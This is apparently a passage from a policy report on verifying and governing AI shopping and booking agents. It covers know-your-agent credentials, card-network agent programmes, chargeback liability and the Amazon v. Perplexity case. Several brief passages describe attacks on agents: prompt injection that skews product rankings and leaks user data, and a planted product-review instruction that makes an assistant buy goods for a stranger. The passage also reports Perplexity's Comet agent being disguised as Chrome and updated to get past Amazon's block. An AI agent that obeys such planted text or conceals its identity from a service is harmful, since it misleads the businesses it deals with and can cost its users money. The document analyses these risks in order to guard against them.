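Share orders are also easy for an exchange to check. Each has a price and a quantity, so software can reject one that is far too large. Hotel bookings are nearly as easy to check, and a hotel could already require a phone call for any request above ten rooms without knowing who runs the agent. A service has much less to measure when an agent writes emails or negotiates contracts.

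Even in finance, an AI agent can go unrecorded when it belongs to a customer. If an investor's AI assistant chooses a share and places the order through an ordinary European brokerage account, the broker's report would name the investor but not the assistant. Under guidelines from ESMA (2016), a broker that merely carries out a client's decision leaves the field for its own decision-maker blank. Europe's codes cover algorithms inside investment firms, which made sense when few people outside those firms had trading algorithms.

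The rules on "direct electronic access" are closer to what is needed for AI agents. Under this arrangement, a member of an exchange lets a client send orders through the member's connection. The member must vet the client, monitor its orders and set limits that the client can't change. The member is also responsible to the regulator for the client's compliance. The exchange must be able to stop the client's orders without stopping the member's own.

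A booking platform could do the same for a travel company's software agent. It would admit the company, cap the size of its bookings and cut off the agent if it started reserving rooms by the dozen. Card networks could apply similar controls when an agent pays. But a booking platform controls only the bookings made through it, and the agent could still book through the hotel's own website. A broker's customer cannot bypass the broker in this way, because the exchange accepts orders only from its members and the clients they sponsor.

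## Know-your-agent services sold by identity-verification firms

Several companies that check customers for banks now offer to vet AI agents and issue their credentials. A hotel that takes bookings from strangers needs an outside firm to do this vetting, whereas a stock exchange can vet its own members.

### Where the name came from

The identity-verification firm Trulioo says that it and PayOS, a company that builds payment tools for agents, "first introduced" know your agent. They set out the idea in a 2025 white paper, *Know Your Agent (KYA)*. Others may have used such an obvious phrase earlier.

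The idea of know-your-agent checks soon spread to investors. In a16z crypto's *AI in 2026*, a set of predictions from December 2025, Circle co-founder Sean Neville wrote that merchants would keep blocking agents until signed credentials linked each agent to whoever it represents.

Several other firms now sell similar services. Skyfire, a payments company, has published a format for agent credentials called KYAPay. The credit bureau Experian launched Agent Trust in April 2026 (Experian, 2026). DigiCert, which issues security certificates for websites, offers an "AI Agent Passport", according to its *AI Agent Trust Overview*. The identity firms Incode, Sumsub and Microblink all added ways to tie an agent to a verified person in 2026, according to Microblink's own comparison, *Best Identity Verification Platforms in 2026*.

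Identity-verification firms differ in which party they check first. Trulioo starts with the company behind the agent, and Experian starts with the consumer the agent shops for. If a travel company's agent booked 36 hotel rooms for a wedding customer and the rooms stayed empty, Trulioo's check would lead the hotel to the travel company, and Experian's would lead it to the customer. KYAPay covers both parties.

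### How Trulioo and KYAPay work

As of December 2026, Trulioo's service is in alpha, an early test release. It is open only to organisations whose web domains Trulioo has enabled, according to the product page, *Know Your Agent (KYA)*.

KYAPay is further along and has some early production use. *KYAPay Token* (Agarwal and Jones, 2026), an Internet-Draft last revised in November, defines the credential. A companion draft from July, *Using KYAPay Tokens* (Agarwal, Jones and Thumma, 2026), explains how services should check it. Thumma works for Akamai, which delivers and protects websites for other companies. Neither draft is an IETF standard.

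Trulioo verifies the business by running business-identity and anti-money-laundering checks and confirming that the company controls its web domain. Trulioo calls this company the developer and treats it as responsible for the agent. This works for the travel company, which built its own booking agent. If the travel company had rented the agent from a software firm, the checks might identify only the software firm.

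A KYAPay issuer has more to verify: who the agent acts for, which company runs it (the "agent platform") and which agent it is. The drafts leave the methods to the issuer. Agarwal and colleagues allow verification to start with a check as light as confirming an email address and become stricter when a service demands it. A token can list the methods used, which a careful business would want to see, but the list is optional.

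The next step is to tie the agent to the business. Trulioo links the agent's cryptographic key to the verified company and records a "fingerprint" that covers the agent's purpose, data access and authority, and how people can control it. Services can later check whether the fingerprint still matches what Trulioo approved. In KYAPay, the issuer's signature covers the user, the platform and the agent together, so swapping any one of them invalidates the token.

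In Trulioo's 2025 description of the service, this stage also "locked" the agent's code so that only an approved version could run. The alpha's four steps do not include a lock. A lock would have done little for the hotel, because an agent built on a language model can book 40 rooms instead of 4 without any change to its code.

The two services differ most on the user's consent. Trulioo's 2025 plan included capturing the user's permission, but the alpha records only what the agent may do. The wedding customer takes no part in any of the alpha's four steps. By contrast, a valid KYAPay token means the issuer has verified that a particular person or organisation authorised the agent to act for them. The token can also include when and how that person last proved their identity.

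Trulioo then issues a "Digital Agent Passport", a signed token that it also stores in its own agent registry. The accompanying statement of the agent's scope expires after a set time, and Trulioo can revoke it earlier. The issuer of a KYAPay token creates it for one seller, and the draft's sample token expires after five minutes.

A service checks a Trulioo passport by querying Trulioo, which returns the agent's current status. With KYAPay, the service downloads the issuer's public key in advance and checks each token itself. This is faster and doesn't depend on the issuer being online, but the service doesn't learn of anything that has happened since the issuer signed the token.

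Short lifetimes matter for KYAPay because most of its tokens work for anyone who holds them. The draft recommends that services allow for clock differences of 30 seconds at both the start and end of a token's life. A thief who copied a five-minute token would therefore have up to six minutes to use it, and only with the seller it names. Issuers can prevent this by tying the token to a secret key that the agent must use to sign every request. Agarwal and colleagues made this optional because signing every request is burdensome and would discourage adoption.

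After issuing a passport, Trulioo monitors the company and the agent and updates the passport when something important changes. The July KYAPay draft has no revocation mechanism. It relies on tokens expiring quickly and on issuers refusing to create new ones for a bad agent. Services may report bad behaviour to the issuer, but the draft doesn't specify how to send a report or how an issuer would recognise a false one. A competitor could try to get the travel company's agent cut off by inventing complaints.

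### The hotel receives a token

Suppose the travel company uses KYAPay, and the agent attaches a token to its request for 40 rooms. The hotel's web-security provider confirms that a trusted issuer signed the token, that it hasn't expired and that it names the hotel's web address. The provider normally blocks automated traffic, but it lets this request through.

The hotel learns the names of the travel company's platform and the agent from the token. Optional fields may also give the company's legal name, email address and telephone number. By default, the hotel sees the wedding customer only as a random-looking code. The issuer can add the customer's name if the hotel needs it for the booking and the customer has agreed.

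The hotel does not learn how many rooms the customer wanted. The token has an optional field for the scope of the agent's authority, but the draft doesn't define values for hotel rooms, so the hotel could read a limit of four rooms only if it and the issuer had agreed on a format.

A payment token might catch the error if an agent ordered 40 hotel rooms instead of four. KYAPay's payment tokens specify an amount and a seller. If each room cost €150 for one night and the customer had approved €600, the hotel would see that the payment didn't cover the €6,000 order. KYAPay tokens that use cards rely on credentials from the card networks' own programmes for agents.

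But the drafts don't specify how an agent obtains a token. If the confused agent asked for €6,000 and the issuer didn't check with the customer, the payment would match the mistaken order. Many hotels also take payment on arrival, so there might be no payment token. Agarwal and colleagues advise services to accept an identity token alone for actions that don't involve a payment, which would let the 40-room reservation through.

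The token is more useful once the hotel becomes suspicious. The hotel can call the travel company and, while it waits, refuse further bookings from this customer, this agent or the whole platform. Other hotels that have had similar trouble can see that they dealt with the same company, because the platform's identity is the same everywhere, but they can't match the customer's code, because each seller sees a different one.

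The issuer could match the codes. It must keep a record of every token, including the seller it was for, so it will have a list of where each customer's agents have tried to shop. The draft requires issuers to protect these records but leaves national law to determine how long issuers keep them and when they hand them over. It also doesn't define a way for a hotel to query the records.

Agarwal and Jones require issuers to record how they verified the customer and which personal details the customer agreed to share, but not what task the customer set. To find out that the order was for four rooms, the hotel would have to ask the travel company, even if the issuer cooperated fully.

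### A known operator, an authorised action and good behaviour

Marketing for these services often conflates three claims: that someone knows who operates the agent, that the user authorised what it is doing, and that it will behave well. Trulioo has said that KYA verifies an agent's developer, code, user consent and behaviour in real time, but its alpha version does much less.

| Claim | Trulioo's alpha | KYAPay |
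|---|---|---|
| The operator is known | Supported when the developer is also the operator | Supported, if the issuer checked the platform carefully |
| The user authorised the action | Not supported; shows the agent's general scope | Partly supported; shows that the user authorised the agent, and a payment token adds an amount and a seller |
| The agent will behave well | Not supported | Not supported |

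Trulioo states that "Verification does not guarantee an agent's future behavior." Elsewhere on the same page, it describes KYA as verifying both the accountable party and "the agent's behavior", but the information it collects is about what the agent is supposed to do.

In *AI Agent Identity Verification*, written for Experian, Burrows (2026) distinguishes more carefully between identity, authorisation and intent, and defines intent as whether the requested transaction falls within what the person allowed. On this definition, the request for 40 rooms fails the test of intent, although the agent is genuine and has permission to book. Experian aims to capture consent and intent, but software can only compare an order with the user's wishes if someone has recorded those wishes in enough detail.

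Research on payment protocols supports distinguishing what an agent is authorised to do from how it behaves. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed "mandates" to record what a user has authorised. Trulioo joined the project in December 2025 to show how its passport could work with the protocol, Biometric Update reported. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, describes an earlier experiment by Debi and colleagues on an AP2-style shopping agent. Malicious text fed to the agent changed how it ranked products and made it leak the user's data, even though the mandates were properly signed.

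Proof of authorisation can itself be faulty. The same analysis describes work by Lan and colleagues, who found ways to reuse a mandate or attach it to a different transaction without detection. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) used a tool that searches mathematical models of protocols for flaws, and identified 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies across AP2 and three other protocols. Neither paper tested a KYA product, but a passport that relies on such a protocol could inherit its weaknesses.

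A track record is the best basis for predicting an agent's behaviour. Experian says its agent registry continuously evaluates how agents behave. A hotel could reasonably trust an agent that has made 10,000 bookings without incident more than one that started yesterday. The record becomes less informative whenever the operator changes the model, and it can't show how the agent would respond to an attack it has never faced.

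### Who checks the issuers

On the web, certificate authorities vouch for sites, and browser makers stop trusting authorities that prove careless. Agarwal and colleagues warn services not to assume that anything comparable exists for KYAPay issuers, so each hotel or its security provider has to choose which issuers to trust. Accepting only one would turn away honest agents that another firm has verified, but accepting them all would let a fraudster apply to the least careful issuer.

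Trulioo's white paper proposed "Digital Passport Authorities" that would issue and revoke passports, according to Biometric Update's *Trulioo partners with payment platform Worldpay to offer Know Your Agent*. Identity firms, payment networks or industry groups could run them. This would spread the work of issuing passports, but someone would still need the power to remove a bad authority.

Trulioo also keeps a public log meant to let outsiders confirm that it recorded a credential. It discloses that it alone signs the log and that no independent witnesses check whether it shows different versions to different people. Trulioo also has a public directory of customers' agents. Owners choose whether to appear in it, and a listing doesn't prove that the owner controls the agent's web domain or secret key.

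These private registries are therefore a poor substitute for the public register that Hadfield proposes. An operator rejected by every issuer may have nowhere to appeal.

### Whether the checks reduce fraud

There is no known independent test of whether any of these services reduces fraud. The available figures, which come mainly from companies that sell fraud prevention or payment services, do not measure this effect.

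Some merchants are interested in selling to agents. Ravelin's *The agentic commerce gold rush is on* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,504 fraud and payments professionals at large merchants in ten countries. In January 2026, 44 percent said their companies were already integrating protocols for AI shopping, and another 32 percent planned to within six months. Only 29 percent felt very prepared. The survey measured plans and opinions about agent shopping in general, so it doesn't show how many merchants use know-your-agent checks.

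Announced partnerships are also weak evidence of use. In August 2025, the payments company Worldpay agreed to offer Trulioo's framework to its million merchants, but more than a year later Trulioo's product was still in alpha. Akamai, a web-security company, has joined Experian and Skyfire's partnership. This could matter more because Akamai can check tokens for many sites without each site building its own system.

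The clearest commercial case for KYA is that it could help companies avoid turning away legitimate customers. A survey by the fraud-prevention company Darwinium found that 48 percent of respondents allow legitimate agent traffic by default and 31 percent block it unless they have explicitly approved it. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports that companies estimate they lose an average of $3 million a year by blocking legitimate bots. In the Darwinium survey, 46 percent named authentication and identity binding as the main barriers to managing agent traffic, The Paypers reported. KYA firms sell both, though demand for these services isn't evidence that they work.

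Figures on rising fraud don't isolate fraud by AI agents. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* reports a 25 percent increase over six months in malicious transactions started by bots, and 40 percent in the United States. The category covers all bots, most of which may be unrelated to AI agents. *Visibility and Control to Protect Against AI Agent Commerce Fraud* (Guhathakurta, 2026) cites a 7,851 percent (roughly 80-fold) rise in traffic from AI agents during 2025, as measured by the security company HUMAN. That figure doesn't show how many of the visits were fraudulent.

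A better test would require credentials from a random half of the agents that visit a group of merchants. Researchers could then compare the rate of disputed payments in the two halves and count the honest customers whom the check turned away. Comparing agents that have credentials with agents that don't would be misleading, since honest operators may be more willing to apply. The test would also have to include enough merchants to show whether fraudsters had moved to sites without checks.

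Even that test could miss the hotel's problem, because the travel company is honest and would pass any identity check. Researchers would also need to count mistaken orders and measure how quickly merchants reached someone who could cancel them.

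## How Visa and Mastercard admit shopping agents

Visa and Mastercard now vet shopping agents too. Unlike the identity-verification firms, they run payment systems that most online shops already use, so they can refuse an agent's payment as well as tell shops whether to trust it. Mastercard announced its programme, Agent Pay, in 2025. In October of that year, Visa and Cloudflare introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which they developed together to let shops recognise agents that Visa has approved. The protocol is part of a wider Visa programme called Visa Intelligent Commerce.

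### Who can enrol and what the networks check

The networks mainly deal with "agent platforms", the companies that offer agents to shoppers. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for online shops, gives ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples. According to the guide, the card networks check four things before they certify an agent. The agent must confirm the shopper's identity and get explicit permission to buy; never handle the real card number; record and pass on exactly what the shopper asked for, including quantities and limits; and follow privacy rules.

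The network then adds the agent to a registry that shops can query. In June, Visa (2026) announced an Agentic Directory that also lists shops, so that agents can avoid fake ones.

The requirement to capture the shopper's wishes accurately is the hardest to guarantee. In November, Visa (2026) published a test of 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television for someone who is unsure what they need. The models failed 42.8 percent of attempts, and the best model failed almost 18 percent. These figures are not an error rate for live purchases, because the test is harder than many of them: a model also fails if it picks a suitable product without asking enough questions to justify the choice. The results suggest that a network can certify that an agent records its instructions, but not that it will interpret them correctly.

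People who run open-source agents such as OpenClaw for themselves have no such certification. Mastercard advises shops not to block these agents just because they are unregistered, and to apply the same checks they use for any online card payment. Enrolment therefore makes it easier for an agent to shop but is not strictly required.

In practice, shops may turn away the hobbyists' agents that Mastercard wants them to accept. Cloudflare planned a setting that would let a website admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping*. It was meant for shops that want to block most other automated traffic, which would include hobbyists' agents.

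### One purchase, from instruction to payment

Suppose a shopper in Ohio asks an enrolled assistant to buy waterproof hiking boots in size 9 for no more than $180.

1. The shopper logs in to the assistant, perhaps with a fingerprint, and authorises it to make the purchase.
2. The assistant visits several shops and signs each request with a secret key. A shop's web-security provider fetches the matching public key from the network's directory and checks the signature. Each signature has an expiry time and a one-time number, so that a thief can't copy a request and send it again.
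3. The assistant chooses a pair for $165. Its platform gets a payment token from the network, which is a substitute card number that the network can limit to one shop, a maximum amount or a short period.
4. The assistant types the token into the shop's ordinary card field. The shop's payment processor sends it to the network, which exchanges it for the real card details, and the shopper's bank approves or refuses the payment.

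Under Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework*, the shop needs little new software because the web-security provider checks the signature and the agent uses the existing checkout form. The shop receives a normal order, a token and proof of which agent sent the request. Visa's protocol can also link the agent to a customer's existing account with the shop, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons of the rules as of April 2026.

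In this basic process, the shop never sees the shopper's original instruction. In Mastercard's sample request, the signature covers the website's address and the page but not the contents of the order, so it would still be valid if the assistant confused the size with the quantity and ordered nine pairs.

A valid signature doesn't prove that an agent is enrolled with a card network. ChatGPT's agent signs its requests with a general-purpose label instead of a card network's label, so the shop also has to check which directory holds the key. Mastercard tells shops to reject any signature that is valid for more than eight minutes, but the signature in its own sample request is valid for an hour.

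### How a network can remove an agent

A network could delete the agent's public key from its directory. A shop that then looked up the key wouldn't find it and, if it followed Mastercard's checklist, would block the request. This would stop every copy of the agent, but the deletion might take a while to affect shops whose security providers had saved the key.

The network could also refuse to issue or exchange the agent's tokens. This would stop the payment even at a shop that never checks signatures. The off-switch in Hadfield's proposal, by contrast, works only if each service checks the register. Cancelling a single token would stop one shopper's agent and leave the others running.

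The technical means of removing an agent are clearer than the procedure. Mastercard's guide gives no grounds for removal and doesn't mention notice or an appeal. A removed agent could still make card payments if its users gave it their ordinary card numbers.

### Who pays when a purchase goes wrong

A shopper can dispute a card payment by asking the bank to reverse it, which is called a chargeback. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling disputes, says that purchases by agents mostly follow the rules for other online card sales. The shop bears the loss unless it wins the dispute or the buyer went through an authentication step that makes the bank responsible for fraud.

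Agents have trouble with that authentication step because the usual system, 3-D Secure, may send the shopper a code or ask for a fingerprint, and an agent can't respond. Mastercard advises shops to skip this check for verified agents, or to proceed if it fails. A shop that does so may lose its protection against fraud losses, unless the network accepts the shopper's login to the assistant as a substitute. A newer version of 3-D Secure avoids the problem by letting the shopper approve the payment in a banking app.

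Visa released a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). FBT Gibbons reports that Visa's rules now require agent purchases to use a token issued for the purpose and to meet Visa's identity verification standards. Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents as of that month, so lawyers had to work from rules written for other purchases. Those rules distinguish between payments the cardholder takes part in and payments a shop takes later with the cardholder's permission, such as a subscription renewal. A payment fits neither description if an agent waits a week for a sale and then buys boots from a shop the cardholder has never used.

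Suppose the assistant orders boots in the wrong size. A chargeback would probably fail, because the shopper authorised the assistant to buy boots and the shop delivered what it ordered. *Market Pulse*, a newsletter from the web-agent company TinyFish, points out that the chargeback process checks only whether the cardholder authorised the payment, and doesn't yet collect evidence of how the agent interpreted the request. The shopper would have to rely on the shop's returns policy or a refund from the assistant's provider. American Express, by contrast, has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*.

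Suppose a shopper sets a limit of $180 and the assistant tries to pay $260. If the token had that limit, the payment would fail. If the limit existed only in the chat, a shopper with a debit card would depend on Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, which treats a transfer as unauthorised if another person initiated it without actual authority from the consumer. FBT Gibbons thinks the purchase may count as authorised, because the shopper gave the assistant access to the account. The shopper could reasonably answer that the assistant had no authority to spend more than $180. US regulators have not settled the question. Credit cards come under Regulation Z, and the bank might handle the same complaint as a billing dispute.

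**A hijacked agent.** A criminal could plant an instruction in a product review that makes the assistant buy $170 headphones and send them to a stranger. The shopper has a stronger claim here because the criminal had no authority to start the purchase, but the bank could point out that the shopper's own assistant paid with a valid token. If the bank refunds the shopper and passes the loss on to an honest shop, the shop could lose both the headphones and the money. Chargebacks divide losses among shoppers, shops and banks, so the assistant's provider would pay only if a contract or some other law required it, even though the provider was probably best placed to prevent the attack.

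All three disputes depend partly on what the shopper told the agent. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference in November. The evidence shops already use doesn't show what the shopper authorised either. A Visa programme helps shops contest false fraud claims by showing that the cardholder took part in the purchase, but an agent can use the cardholder's account and card to buy something the cardholder never wanted. Visa also requires order confirmations to be kept for 120 days, according to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, but a confirmation for size 6 boots doesn't show that the shopper asked for size 9.

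Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent, an open standard, with Google and published it in March 2026. The standard creates a tamper-resistant record that links the shopper's identity, instructions and resulting purchase, and shows each party only the parts it needs. Fiserv, a payments company that supports the standard, expects it to help shops in disputes, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Such a record would settle a dispute over a $180 limit, but it would be much less useful if the shopper's instructions were vague, such as "decent boots, not too expensive".

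### How much people use these programmes

Both programmes handle real purchases. Mastercard planned to enable Agent Pay for all its US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season, starting with customers of Citi and U.S. Bank. It has since completed live agent transactions in Thailand and Latin America. Visa runs a scheme in which banks test agent payments with live cards and real shops. In June 2026, Mastercard extended Agent Pay to agents that buy services from each other, with more than 30 companies among its first supporters (Mastercard, 2026).

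Shopping agents still seem to make few purchases. Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners in October 2026 and expected to double that within months, according to *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026). It processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expected agentic commerce to remain "very small" next to the rest of Visa's business through 2027. Visa had earlier forecast millions of agent transactions by the 2026 holidays, according to Mastercard's guide. Ten million would be about one in 28,000 of Visa's annual transactions.

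Research that Mastercard cited in July 2026 put agents' share of global e-commerce at 0.4 percent of transactions and 0.2 percent of transaction value. If these estimates are right, the average agent purchase is about half the size of the average online purchase. The estimates may include purchases by agents outside the card networks' programmes. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that one reason for the low numbers is that many shoppers don't yet want an agent to spend their money.

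With so few purchases and no published figures on disputes, it is too early to tell whether enrolled agents cause fewer losses than others.

### Private enrolment or a public register

The card networks have moved faster than the EU. Visa had a protocol by October 2025, rules for agents by April 2026 and a directory by June. The EU's database of high-risk AI systems, required by a 2024 law, is still a trial site with test entries. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, which had to get 27 countries to agree, while the networks could add agents to contracts and technology they already had.

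Visa and Mastercard are also better equipped to enforce rules than most public registrars. Shops depend on card payments, and the networks already monitor how many disputes each shop has. Chargeflow warns that disputes over agent purchases count towards those totals even if an outside guarantee repays the shop. Shops therefore have a reason to be careful about which agents they serve, without a new law or an inspector. The networks can also work across borders more easily because they already operate worldwide. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the two networks and the payments company Ant International are trying to make their agent protocols compatible.

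But the networks can only enforce their rules on agents that pay by card. An agent that sends fraudulent emails, breaks into a computer or reserves hotel rooms payable on arrival doesn't need a payment token. Even an agent that buys things can avoid cards. FBT Gibbons cites x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay in stablecoins, digital money usually tied to the dollar. These payments settle instantly, and the buyer has no right to a chargeback. An agent removed by a card network could switch to x402 and take its users with it, and they probably wouldn't realise how much protection they had lost.

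The networks also have their own interests. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokenised versions of shoppers' chosen cards. It does not let enrolled agents use a card that the shopper has already saved with a shop. Mastercard has a sound reason, since the shopper's bank couldn't otherwise tell that an agent was buying, but the rule also makes enrolled agents go through the networks' token systems. Axios' *Mastercard moves to set the rules for AI commerce* (2026) describes a contest over who controls trust, identity and payments, and FBT Gibbons expects the networks' conditions for taking part to raise questions under competition law.

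A government that removed an agent from a public register would normally have to give reasons that a court could review. Removal by a card network could do similar damage to a small agent company, but the company might have only a contract to rely on. Legislators could reduce this risk without building their own register by requiring the networks to publish their grounds for removal and offer an independent appeal.

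## Amazon v. Perplexity and the duties of services that deal with agents

A shop that wants to turn away an AI agent has to recognise it first. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that, according to Amazon, posed as a person using an ordinary browser. The case raised the previously undecided question of whether an agent breaks hacking law when it enters a customer's account against the shop's wishes.

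The agent is a feature of Comet, Perplexity's web browser. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes how it works. The user asks for a product, and the agent takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions on where to go next, and the browser carries them out. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

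### Amazon's demand and Perplexity's answer

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity's chief executive on Amazon's behalf, traces the dispute to November 2024, when a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies agreed on terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet logging in to customers' own accounts, labeled as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.

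In the letter, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet, identify the agent whenever it was in the store, and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do there. One main reason was that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery option and didn't offer customers the chance to add an item to a delivery already on its way. The other was that security researchers had shown that attackers could hijack Comet, and Amazon argued that it couldn't manage the risk from an agent it couldn't detect.

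Perplexity replied in a blog post that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. Perplexity regards Comet as the user's own assistant and therefore different from a bot that collects data for a company. Perplexity also said Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

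The commercial point has some merit. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, points out that many Amazon searches return products whose sellers have paid for a high position, and that an agent can ignore these placements. The post, whose author used to work at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also defends the Chrome label. Other browsers, such as Vivaldi and Brave, often use it too, because websites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. This reasonably explains the label, but it doesn't explain the new version that appeared the day after Amazon blocked the old one.

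### The rulings so far

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In the passages that Educated Guesswork quotes, the complaint accuses Perplexity of entering Amazon's computers without authorization and obtaining customers' private data. It also alleges an intent to defraud, because Comet's requests appeared to come from logged-in customers.

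On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as Search Engine Journal reported. On this reasoning, an agent needs permission from both the customer and the shop. She relied on a 2016 case in which Power Ventures kept accessing Facebook accounts with the users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the order also required Perplexity to delete the customer data its agent had collected from password-protected pages.

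The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction and then overturned it on August 4. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. According to Ropes & Gray, the court held that "whoever" means a person and that Comet's agent, however advanced, is a tool. The user, whose browser sent the requests, was therefore the one who accessed Amazon. In the Power Ventures case, the court had focused on authorization and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary people who use an AI browser into criminals.

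At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that Perplexity must be doing the accessing, because the agent stops when it loses its connection to Perplexity's servers. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's own computer. The agent would then work without the connection, and Amazon would probably dislike it just as much. But the opposing argument also has a weakness, according to the blog. A company could send its own commands through a customer's browser, so traffic from the customer's computer doesn't prove that the customer is directing it.

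The law firm ZwillGen notes that the judges declined to decide whether a developer with more control over its agent might be the one accessing a website. The judges also said that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents.

As a side effect, the ruling gives developers a reason to build agents that are harder for shops to recognise. An agent that runs on its developer's servers is easier to recognise than one that runs in the user's browser, but it contacts shops directly, so its developer has less protection under the court's reasoning.

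Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). It accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and says that server evidence contradicts what the judges heard. This could matter a lot because the August ruling depended on the details of how Comet works. Both courts have ruled only on the temporary injunction, so the main case is still undecided.

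### Identification, refusal and checking

Amazon v. Perplexity raises separate questions about identifying agents and refusing them, though people discuss the case as if it were about one thing. A law could require agents to identify themselves without letting shops refuse them, and it could also let shops refuse agents without requiring anyone to check who they are.

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, but the Ninth Circuit did not find such a duty in the CFAA. It also did not approve of agents disguising themselves. The judges said in a footnote that Amazon could still enforce its terms as a private contract, and an earlier case suggests that such a claim could succeed. hiQ, a company that copied public data from LinkedIn, won a CFAA ruling in the Ninth Circuit in 2022. According to Ropes & Gray, the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement,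 and the case ended with hiQ owing $500,000 and subject to a permanent injunction.

A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon's customers accepted its terms when they opened their accounts, but Amazon has to show that Perplexity also had an obligation to it. The accounts that Perplexity managed in 2024 might help Amazon show this. Suing customers instead would be slow and very unpopular. Educated Guesswork objects to the whole approach because a website that can use its terms to dictate its visitors' software could also forbid ad blockers. The objection is strongest for software that only changes what the user sees. An agent that places orders can leave a business with returns, disputes or 36 empty hotel rooms, so the business has a better reason to ask what it is dealing with.

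The August ruling doesn't require Amazon to serve AI agents. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Users saw a message saying that continued access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke terms they had accepted. Constantin reports that Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use a password from secure storage without seeing it.

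Amazon blocked Muse even though, according to Amazon, the agent did not identify itself. Most shops are far less able to detect agents and would depend much more on agents identifying themselves honestly. Amazon's terms do little to encourage this. According to Cooley, they require agents to identify themselves but also confine them to the public parts of the site, so an agent that identified itself still couldn't buy anything from a customer's account.

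The case doesn't address whether a shop must check an agent. Amazon claims a right to know who is in its store, and neither court suggested that it has a duty to find out. American shops and hotels, unlike banks, generally break no rule by dealing with an unknown agent.

### Contracts made by software

An order that no human has read can still form a binding contract. Under Ohio's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The section, which Trellis reproduces in *Automated transaction contracts terms*, applies the same rule when software deals with a person. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule for cases where the law attributes the software's action to the person it would bind.

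These American rules settle whether software can make a contract, but they leave the harder question of mistakes largely to ordinary contract law. The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2025), from the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL), goes further. The UN General Assembly recommended it to governments in December 2024, but it has legal force only where a country enacts it.

Under the Model Law, a court can't reject a contract merely because no human reviewed what the software did. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who is responsible for the software's actions. Otherwise, the person who used the system for that purpose is responsible, even if the result was unexpected. But the other party can't rely on an unexpected action if the person responsible could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not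 expect it.

If this law applied to the booking agent that reserved 40 rooms instead of four, the reservation would count as somebody's act, most likely the travel company's, since it uses the agent to make bookings. To escape the contract, the company would have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the error. That would be hard, because anyone who runs an agent built on a language model now has good reason to expect an occasional strange order. The company would also have to show that the hotel should have realised something was wrong. A request for 40 rooms looks like a conference or a coach party, so the hotel would probably win.

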